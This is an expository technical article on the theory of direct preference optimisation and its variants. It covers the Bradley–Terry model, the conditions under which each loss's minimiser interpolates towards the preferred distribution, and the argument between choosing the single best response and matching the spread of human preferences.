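# Formal criteria for preference-optimisation losses, and how DPO and its variants meet them

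## Preference pairs, the reference model and the family of DPO losses

Preference optimisation trains a large language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. It comes after pre-training on large amounts of text and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards responses with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) merged these two steps in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves by minimising a single loss, a formula that assigns a number to each possible state of the model.

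Many variants of the DPO loss followed. Comparing them by experiment takes a lot of computing, and each variant has its own settings to tune. Part of the literature therefore studies what model a loss would produce if training reached the loss's exact minimum. This approach allows proofs, but it needs precise definitions of the data, the model and the losses.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

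A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator chose. The chosen response is the winner, $y_w$, and the other is the loser, $y_l$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from several models. The models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator chose the second. Other pairs differ in tone. In an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a student wants help answering a professor's email about a late assignment. The winner drafts a polite apology, and the loser suggests saying that the student was busy and the professor will have to deal with it. In both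 examples, the label records neither the reason for the choice nor how close the choice was.

A much-used public collection, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written responses and one label.

A policy $\pi$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token of $y$. DPO depends on the fact that anyone who has the model can therefore compute the probability of any response, even a very unlikely one. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, normally the supervised fine-tuned one, and the trained model should stay close to it. When no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make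 one by first training on the winning responses alone.

To get from labels to a target for training, one needs an assumption about where the labels come from. Write $p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ for the probability that a person drawn at random from the population prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a score $r^*(x,y)$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the assumed probability is

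$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. One justification, which Zeng and colleagues set out, is that an annotator perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a longer right tail, exactly this formula results.

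The assumption has two consequences. First, only differences between scores affect the preferences, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. Second, the scores place all responses on a single scale, so preferences cannot form a cycle. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, construct a case the model cannot represent, in which the first option beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. Even without cycles the model is restrictive, because odds must multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, the model requires that they prefer A to C at exactly 6 to 1.

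### The RLHF objective and its exact solution

In RLHF the first step estimates the scores. Developers fit a reward model $r$ by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. The second step looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

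The first term is the expected reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This quantity is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The regularisation strength $\lambda > 0$ sets how heavily divergence is penalised relative to reward; many papers write it as $\beta$, and Azar and colleagues write it as $\tau$. The penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and a policy that moves far from them can get high scores for poor text. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

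If the policy can be any probability distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a single rearrangement. Writing the reward as $\lambda \log e^{r/\lambda}$ and moving it inside the logarithm of the KL term turns the objective into

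$$\lambda \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is best when the divergence is zero, so the unique optimum is $\pi = \pi_r$. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by an exponential of the reward and then rescaled to sum to one.

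This formula is impractical to compute directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{510}$ different responses of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach the optimum.

### From the exact solution to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

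$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

So a policy determines the reward for which it would be optimal, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\lambda \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

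$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The sum over all responses has cancelled. It remains to replace the unknown optimum $\pi_r$ by the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to fit it exactly as one would have fitted the reward model. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the probability of $y$ under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the reference. Most of the losses below depend on the difference between the logarithms of this ratio for the winner and the loser, so it helps to give that difference a symbol as well:

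$$h_\theta = \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l), \qquad \ell_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(\lambda h_\theta)\big].$$

The loss is an average over preference pairs. Each pair requires the log-probabilities of two responses under two models, four numbers in all, and no sampling from the model during training. The loss has no separate KL term; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty enters only through the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward and prove that any set of Bradley–Terry preferences has a reward of this form that produces it.

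Training starts from $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $h_\theta = 0$ and every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$. Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(-\lambda h_\theta)$. The weight starts at one half, shrinks towards zero as the implicit reward comes to favour the winner, and grows towards one if it favours the loser.

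DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends less on the Bradley–Terry model being true than the derivation suggests. Azar and colleagues show that the optimal DPO policy and the optimal RLHF policy coincide for any preferences, provided the reward-fitting loss has a minimum at finite rewards. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, both methods fit the same wrong reward.

### IPO: a bounded reward and a squared error

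The proviso about finite rewards is where Azar and colleagues saw trouble. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins needs an infinitely high score, and no finite penalty can hold back an infinite reward. They began from a broader objective, which maximises the expected value of some non-decreasing function $\Psi$ of the preference probability, minus the same KL penalty. Choosing $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, the log-odds, gives back RLHF and DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Choosing $\Psi(q) = q$ gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose reward is

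$$r_{\text{IPO}}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

This is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn at random from the policy that generated the data, which we assume is the reference model. It lies between 0 and 1 and makes sense whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds.

The exact solution of the RLHF problem applies to this reward as to any other. At the optimum, for any two responses, the log-ratio difference must equal $(r_{\text{IPO}}(x,y_1) - r_{\text{IPO}}(x,y_2))/\lambda$. IPO treats that equation as a regression problem and minimises the squared gap between the two sides. The rewards are unknown, but Azar and colleagues prove that one may put a single label in their place, 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost, at the cost of an irrelevant constant. Every pair then enters twice, once in each order, with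 targets $1/\lambda$ and 0. Averaging the two squared errors and completing the square gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h_\theta - \tfrac1\lambda\big)^2 + h_\theta^2\Big] = \Big(h_\theta - \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \ell_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_\theta - \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\big)^2\Big].$$

The constant $1/(2\lambda)$ is thus the midpoint of the two targets. The DPO loss on a pair always falls as $h_\theta$ rises, but the IPO loss increases once $h_\theta$ exceeds $1/(2\lambda)$, so training pushes $h_\theta$ back towards that value.

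### Other convex losses, and other divergences

DPO and IPO apply different curves to the same number $h_\theta$, and nothing in the derivation singles out those two curves. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed that fitting a reward model is an ordinary classification problem, in which the difference between two responses' scores is used to predict which one won. Statisticians have studied many losses for such problems. Generalised preference optimisation (GPO) is the loss $\mathbb{E}[f(\lambda h_\theta)]$ for any convex function $f$ that slopes downwards at zero, so that the first step of training goes in the right direction. The logistic loss $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ gives DPO. The squared loss $(z-1)^2$ gives IPO with a different scale for $\lambda$. Its target for $h_\theta$ is $1/\lambda$, so a GPO run at strength $2\lambda$ has the same minimum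 as an IPO run at $\lambda$. Tang and colleagues also list losses not previously used for preferences, such as the exponential loss $e^{-z}$ from the AdaBoost algorithm. One loss on their list, the Savage loss $1/(1+e^{z})^2$, is not convex, because it is concave for $z$ below $-\log 2$.

The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-z)$, gives what Tang and colleagues call SLiC. It penalises a pair until $\lambda h_\theta$ reaches 1 and then leaves it alone. The name comes from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, whose loss differs in ways that matter for proofs:

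$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - c \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x).$$

Here $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $c$ is a weight. The loss does not use a reference policy. Instead, a supervised term on some target text keeps the model from drifting, so training does not need a second copy of the model in memory. A theorem about SLiC in the GPO form does not directly apply to this original loss.

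A different generalisation changes the penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, were concerned that the KL penalty in its usual direction tends to concentrate probability on few responses, and they replaced it with an $f$-divergence,

$$D_f(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\big(u(y)\big), \qquad u(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

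where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. (This $f$ plays a different role from the one in GPO; the shared letter is an accident of notation.) Choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives back the usual KL penalty.

The difficulty is to make the normalising term cancel again. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero, with one multiplier $c$ for the condition that probabilities sum to one and a multiplier $a(y)$ for the condition that each is non-negative, yields

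$$r(x,y) = \lambda f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + c - a(y).$$

The constant $c$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference. The term $a(y)$ varies between responses and would not cancel, but it can be nonzero only where $\pi(y \mid x) = 0$. Wang and colleagues therefore require that $f'$ be invertible and that its domain exclude zero, so that the optimum never gives any response zero probability. Forward and reverse KL divergence meet these conditions, as do the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a family of $\alpha$-divergences between the two KL divergences, but total variation and chi-squared do not. The resulting loss, $f$-DPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO with $f'$.

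The choice of $f'$ determines how much a given change in a response's probability changes its implicit reward. Under DPO, doubling the probability from its reference value raises the reward by $0.69\lambda$, and halving it lowers the reward by the same amount. Under the forward KL divergence, where $f'(u) = -1/u$, doubling raises the reward by $0.5\lambda$ and halving lowers it by $\lambda$.

### One form for all of them

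Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, wrote a single expression that covers these cases, and Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, developed the theory around it. They call it quasi-convex preference optimisation (QPO):

$$\ell_{\text{QPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\psi\big(\mu[\rho_\theta(y_w)] - \mu[\rho_\theta(y_l)],\; \lambda\big)\Big].$$

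The increasing function $\mu$ converts each ratio $\rho_\theta$ of policy probability to reference probability into a score. The function $\psi$ turns the difference between the two scores into a loss. It must be quasi-convex, which means that it may fall throughout, or fall and then rise, but it cannot fall again after rising.

| Loss | $\mu(u)$ | $\psi(t, \lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log u$ | $\log(1 + e^{-\lambda t})$ |
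| IPO | $\log u$ | $(t - \tfrac{1}{2\lambda})^2$ |
| GPO | $\log u$ | $f(\lambda t)$, with $f$ convex |
| SLiC, in the GPO form | $\log u$ | $\max(0, 1 - \lambda t)$ |
| $f$-DPO | $f'(u)$ | $\log(1 + e^{-\lambda t})$ |

Because $f$ is convex, its derivative $f'$ is increasing, as $\mu$ must be. Hu and colleagues also require $\psi$ to be differentiable. The hinge loss is not differentiable at its corner, but they still count SLiC as a member of the family. The Savage loss is also a member, because it decreases everywhere. The family excludes losses that drop the reference policy or add further terms, such as the original SLiC loss and the later methods SimPO, ORPO, KTO and CPO.

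Although their curves differ, all the losses in the family depend on the policy only through how far it has moved from the reference on the winner and on the loser. If the policy equals the reference, the argument of $\psi$ is zero for every prompt and every pair, no matter how good or bad the reference is there.

### Formal criteria and a three-response example

In this literature, a formal criterion is a statement about the minimiser of a loss, which is the policy with the lowest loss for a given reference policy, set of preference probabilities and value of $\lambda$. An example is "as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the minimiser tends to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$". One can prove or refute such a statement on paper, or check it on a computer with a policy that has three parameters instead of billions. If a general claim about the loss fails in an example this small, the claim is false.

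The analysis makes two idealisations. It allows the policy to be any distribution, ignoring limits from the network or the training schedule. The proofs also mostly use $p^*$ itself, as though the whole population had judged every pair. Actual datasets often have only one label per pair, so the winner's observed win rate is 100% even where people split 60 to 40.

Several of the criteria also need a target. Hu and colleagues define the BT-optimal policy $\pi^*$ as the one whose probability ratios reproduce the population's preferences:

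$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x) + \pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

If the Bradley–Terry model holds with scores $r^*$, this policy is $e^{r^*(x,y)}$ rescaled to sum to one. It does not depend on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ or $\lambda$. The definition is exact, though it is debatable whether a model should respond in these proportions instead of always giving the most popular response.

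Their test case, which they adapted from Azar and colleagues, has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, with

$$\pi^* = (0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1), \qquad \pi_{\text{ref}} = (0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.2).$$

By definition, people prefer A to B with probability $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$, A to C with probability $0.6/0.7 = 6/7$, and B to C with probability $0.3/0.4 = 3/4$. The corresponding odds are 2 to 1, 6 to 1 and 3 to 1. The odds for A over C are the product of the other two, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. The reference model ranks the responses in roughly the right order, but it gives A and B equal probability and gives C twice its probability under $\pi^*$.

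Finding the DPO minimiser here takes a few lines of algebra. For a pair in which $y_1$ wins with probability $p$, the expected loss is $-p \log \sigma(\lambda h) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\lambda h))$, with $h$ now measured from $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is lowest when $\sigma(\lambda h) = p$. Solving for the policy gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

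At $\lambda = 1$ the ratio of A to B is $1 \times 2 = 2$ and the ratio of B to C is $2 \times 3 = 6$, so the minimiser is about $(0.63,\ 0.32,\ 0.05)$. Response C gets half the probability it has under $\pi^*$, because the reference model already gives B twice the probability of C and DPO multiplies that ratio by the population's odds.

IPO has a different minimiser on the same data. If the pairs come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a response ties with itself, the three responses have IPO rewards of about 0.64, 0.48 and 0.26. At $\lambda = 1$ the minimiser is about $(0.45,\ 0.39,\ 0.16)$, which is much nearer the reference than DPO's. The gap between the best and worst rewards is 0.38 for IPO and $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ for DPO, so the same $\lambda$ keeps IPO much closer to the reference. We therefore learn little about two losses by comparing them only at the same $\lambda$.

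## What changing the regularisation strength should do

Developers choose the regularisation strength $\lambda$ largely by trial, so it matters what raising or lowering it should do. It is uncontroversial that at a very high strength the trained policy should equal the reference, because the penalty for any departure outweighs the gain. At a very low strength, the reference has little influence and the policy depends only on the preferences. The model could then defensibly do either of two things. It could always give the response that people like best, or it could give several responses, each roughly in proportion to its popularity. In 2024 Hu and colleagues turned each of these options into a formal criterion.

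### Strong and weak interpolation

Let $\lambda$ range from a lower end $a$ to an upper end $b$. For DPO and IPO these are zero and infinity, which $\lambda$ can approach but not reach. Write $\pi_\lambda$ for the minimiser at strength $\lambda$. Both criteria require that $\pi_\lambda$ tend to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as $\lambda \to b$, and that it interpolate between its two limits for the values in between. They differ only at the lower end:

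$$\text{strong: } \lim_{\lambda \to a} \pi_\lambda = \pi^*, \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } \lim_{\lambda \to a} \pi_\lambda = \pi^\delta.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the BT-optimal policy, and $\pi^\delta$ puts all its probability on the most likely response under $\pi^*$. In the three-response example, $\pi^* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $\pi^\delta = (1, 0, 0)$. The names are a little misleading, because strong interpolation does not imply weak interpolation. No loss can satisfy both unless $\pi^*$ puts all its probability on one response.

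The criteria mainly constrain behaviour at the two limits of $\lambda$, because the condition on intermediate values has no exact definition and a strict reading of it would exclude DPO. If the reference in the example were $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$, the DPO minimiser would give response B a probability of 0.2 at very high $\lambda$, 0.25 at $\lambda = 1$ and almost nothing at very low $\lambda$, so B's probability at $\lambda = 1$ would be higher than at either limit.

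### The DPO minimiser at every strength

Suppose that annotators have compared every pair often enough for the observed shares to equal the population's preference probabilities, and that no response wins every time. In the pairwise formula for the DPO minimiser, the population's odds then equal $\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)/\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)$ under the Bradley–Terry model. Putting this in for every pair gives the whole distribution:

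$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \pi^*(y \mid x)^{1/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; \pi^*(y' \mid x)^{1/\lambda}}.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, $1/\lambda$ tends to zero, so every factor $\pi^*(y \mid x)^{1/\lambda}$ tends to one and the minimiser tends to the reference. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, $1/\lambda$ grows without limit. The ratio of the most preferred response's probability to any other's then tends to infinity, whatever their finite ratio in the reference, so in the limit the most preferred response has all the probability. If two responses tie for first place, they share it in the proportions that the reference gave them. DPO therefore satisfies the weak criterion but fails the strong one. The proof needs every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1. With a single label per pair, that condition fails and the minimiser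 no longer interpolates.

IPO follows the same pattern with a different reward. Its minimiser is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_{\text{IPO}}(x,y)/\lambda}$. This reward never exceeds 1, so IPO has both limits even when some response always wins. The bound also slows the collapse. The table gives the minimisers for the example, where $\pi_{\text{ref}} = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, as rounded probabilities of A, B and C.

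| $\lambda$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52, 0.37, 0.11 | 0.43, 0.40, 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.63, 0.32, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.39, 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.37, 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.82, 0.17, 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 |

The row for 0.1 matters in practice because Hu and colleagues used that value for both methods when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's preference data. At that strength, the exact DPO minimum in the example has already lost almost all variety. A real model need not behave this way, because training usually stops well short of the minimum.

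No value of $\lambda$ gives $\pi^*$ in this example. DPO matches the ratio of A to B only at $\lambda = 1$, where it makes B six times as probable as C instead of three times. It matches the ratio of B to C at a $\lambda$ of about 2.7, but the ratio of A to B is then wrong. IPO matches the ratio of A to B at a $\lambda$ of about 0.22, where it makes B 5.5 times as probable as C.

DPO still comes close to $\pi^*$ at $\lambda = 1.2$, where its minimiser is about $(0.598, 0.335, 0.067)$, within 0.04 of $\pi^*$ for every response. How close it can come depends on the reference. Setting $\pi_\lambda = \pi^*$ in the formula shows that a DPO run at strength $\lambda$ ends exactly at $\pi^*$ when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $(\pi^*)^{1 - 1/\lambda}$. A uniform reference meets this condition at $\lambda = 1$, and a flattened version of $\pi^*$ meets it at some higher value. With such references,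 the minimiser passes through $\pi^*$ as $\lambda$ falls and then continues to the single best response. A developer who wanted to stop at $\pi^*$ would have to know in advance how the reference differs from it.

### Why no loss in the family meets the strong criterion

To see whether another curve stops at the right place, we can work out what each one does for a single pair. Suppose a share $p > 1/2$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $h$ be the log-ratio difference from $y_1$ to $y_2$. Minimising the expected loss over $h$ gives the following.

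| Loss | Best $h$ | $p = 0.51$, $\lambda = 1$ | $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.04 | 2.20 |
| GPO with the exponential loss | $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| IPO | $\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$ | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| SLiC, in the GPO form | $\frac{1}{\lambda}$ | 1 | 1 |

The hinge loss behind SLiC treats a 51% majority the same as a 90% majority, so it discards the strength of a preference at every $\lambda$, while the other three losses preserve it. In all four rows $\lambda$ is in the denominator, so as it falls towards zero, $h$ tends to infinity and the policy collapses onto $y_1$.

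The quasi-convex family also allows curves that depend on $\lambda$ in some other way, for which $h$ might stay finite. Hu and colleagues prove that this does not help: no loss in the family satisfies the strong criterion. Their proof supposes that the minimum lies at some finite log-ratio difference $B(\lambda)$. Then

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y_l \mid x)} = e^{B(\lambda)}\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

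and the left side still depends on the reference. The target $\pi^*$ does not, so the dependence has to vanish in the limit. It vanishes only if $B(\lambda)$ becomes infinite, and in that case one response takes all the probability.

As written, this proof uses the logarithm for $\mu$, the function that converts probability ratios into scores, so it covers DPO, IPO and GPO but not $f$-DPO. A small change extends it to any increasing $\mu$. For one prompt with two responses, the best value of $\mu[\rho(y_1)] - \mu[\rho(y_2)]$ depends only on $p$ and $\lambda$, so it is the same for every reference. Reaching $\pi^*$ requires this value to tend to zero if the reference already equals $\pi^*$, and to something other than zero if it does not. The same value cannot meet both requirements, so $\pi^*$ cannot be reached from both references.

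Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that the argument only requires $\pi^*$ to give each response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the family still fails with a different ideal distribution of this kind. The theorem is a claim about all references at once, so particular references can be exceptions. With a uniform reference and $\lambda \geq 1$, for example, DPO goes from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to exactly $\pi^*$. This exception is of little use for language models, whose references are far from uniform.

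### The synthetic test

Hu and colleagues also ran the example on a computer. The policy had three parameters, one per response, which a softmax function turned into probabilities. The data consisted of the three possible pairs, with labels drawn according to $\pi^*$. Training started from the reference and used Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients. Without rescaling, the DPO gradient would be tiny at small $\lambda$, because it contains $\lambda$ as a factor. DPO and IPO trained for 1,000 passes over the data. $f$-DPO, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence as its penalty, needed 3,000 passes because it converged more slowly.

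All three put essentially all their probability on A at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ and stayed at the reference at $\lambda = 100$. Of the losses tested, only EXPO, which Hu and colleagues designed outside the quasi-convex family, ended at $\pi^*$ for small $\lambda$.

The result at small $\lambda$ is a useful check on $f$-DPO, which the written proof does not cover. The result at large $\lambda$ is weaker evidence, because a policy that starts at the reference would also stay there if training failed to move it. For DPO, the formula confirms the large-$\lambda$ result, giving a minimiser of about $(0.403, 0.400, 0.198)$ at $\lambda = 100$. These results do not establish whether a full-sized language model collapses at a given $\lambda$, which depends on when training stops and on how the network generalises between prompts.

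### The case for one best response

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that whether DPO's collapse is a defect depends on what the model is for. RLHF maximises expected reward, and without a penalty, a model does that by always giving the highest-scoring response. On this view, lowering $\lambda$ should produce weak interpolation.

A separate argument comes from voting theory. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every alternative. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, call it natural to require that a model output a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, and they name this requirement Condorcet consistency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ties aside, a Condorcet winner always exists and is the response with the highest probability under $\pi^*$. Condorcet consistency therefore rules out $\pi^*$ as a target for any prompt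 where the Bradley–Terry model holds and people disagree.

In this example, matching lowers the win rate, the usual measure, so anyone who judges models by it will see the variety of $\pi^*$ as a disadvantage. A policy that always answers A beats the reference in 64% of comparisons, while $\pi^*$ beats it in only 55%. In a direct contest, A beats a response drawn from $\pi^*$ 59% of the time. $\pi^*$ does worse because it gives response C one time in ten, although people prefer A to C by 6 to 1.

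If a tenth of annotators prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, few people would want the model to give that answer a tenth of the time.

### The case for matching the spread of preferences

Hu and colleagues argue for $\pi^*$ with an example in which people like two responses almost equally and strongly dislike a third. A policy that matches these preferences gives the two good responses about equally often and avoids the bad one, whereas a policy that maximises reward always gives the slightly more popular response.

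Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the fullest defence of matching in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They start with a question on which 51% of labellers prefer one response and 49% the other. A reward model that captures this perfectly scores the first response slightly higher, and a policy that maximises the score never gives the second. They think the lost proportions matter for decisions. A restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Disagreement on this scale is common. Xiao and colleagues cite rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier projects with trained labellers.

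Xiao and colleagues' criterion, preference matching, requires $\pi(y \mid x)$ to be proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. If $r$ holds the true Bradley–Terry scores, this policy is the same as $\pi^*$. They apply the criterion only to prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. Excluding factual prompts removes much of the disagreement with people who favour a single best response. It also means that neither limit is right for every prompt, although $\lambda$ is normally one number for the whole dataset.

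Another reason to prefer matching is that one can still recover the best response from a policy that has learned $\pi^*$, by sampling several times and keeping the most frequent answer, whereas a policy that has collapsed to $\pi^\delta$ no longer contains the proportions. In a real model this method works only for short answers, since two long responses are almost never identical.

### Preference matching and preference collapse in RLHF

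Xiao and colleagues also asked which penalty would make RLHF match preferences. Suppose the objective is the expected value of $r(x,y) + R(\pi(y \mid x))$ for some function $R$. At the optimum the derivative with respect to each response's probability must equal a common constant, so $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ is the same for all responses. If the optimum matches preferences, then $r$ equals $\log \pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this leaves

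$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + \text{constant}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants do not affect the optimum, which leaves an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. Entropy measures how spread out the responses are. The usual KL penalty has this form only if $\lambda = 1$ and the reference is uniform, the same case in which DPO recovers $\pi^*$.

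With any other reference, the result is biased even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and the reference recommends apples 80% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$, the optimal policy's odds are the product of these two odds, so it recommends apples about 90% of the time. If the reference recommended apples 99% of the time and people preferred oranges by 70 to 30, the optimal policy would still recommend apples nearly 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version preference collapse.

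This fault differs from the collapse at small $\lambda$, which favours the population's first choice. Here the reference model's most probable response wins, whatever people think of it. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the reference model's influence but exaggerates the majority's preference, and raising it does the opposite.

To see whether reference models are that lopsided, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Meta's open model Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities under the reference. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect the cause is differences in length, because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by another factor below one. That explanation weakens the link to minority opinions, because a model can express one opinion in a vast number of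 wordings, and the opinion's probability is the sum over all of them. One text can therefore be far more probable than another even when the views they express are equally probable.

The first training runs with the entropy bonus went badly. OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model, produced output that was barely language. The output's perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to its own text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of meaningless strings, on which the reward model is unreliable.

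The problem remains even when the reward model is accurate. If one excellent response beats each of 10,000 poor ones 99 times in 100, a policy that matches these preferences exactly gives the excellent response a probability of about 1%, because there are so many poor ones. The three-response example has too few responses to show this effect. Over all possible texts, $\pi^*$ is a sensible target only if something else first restricts the set of responses.

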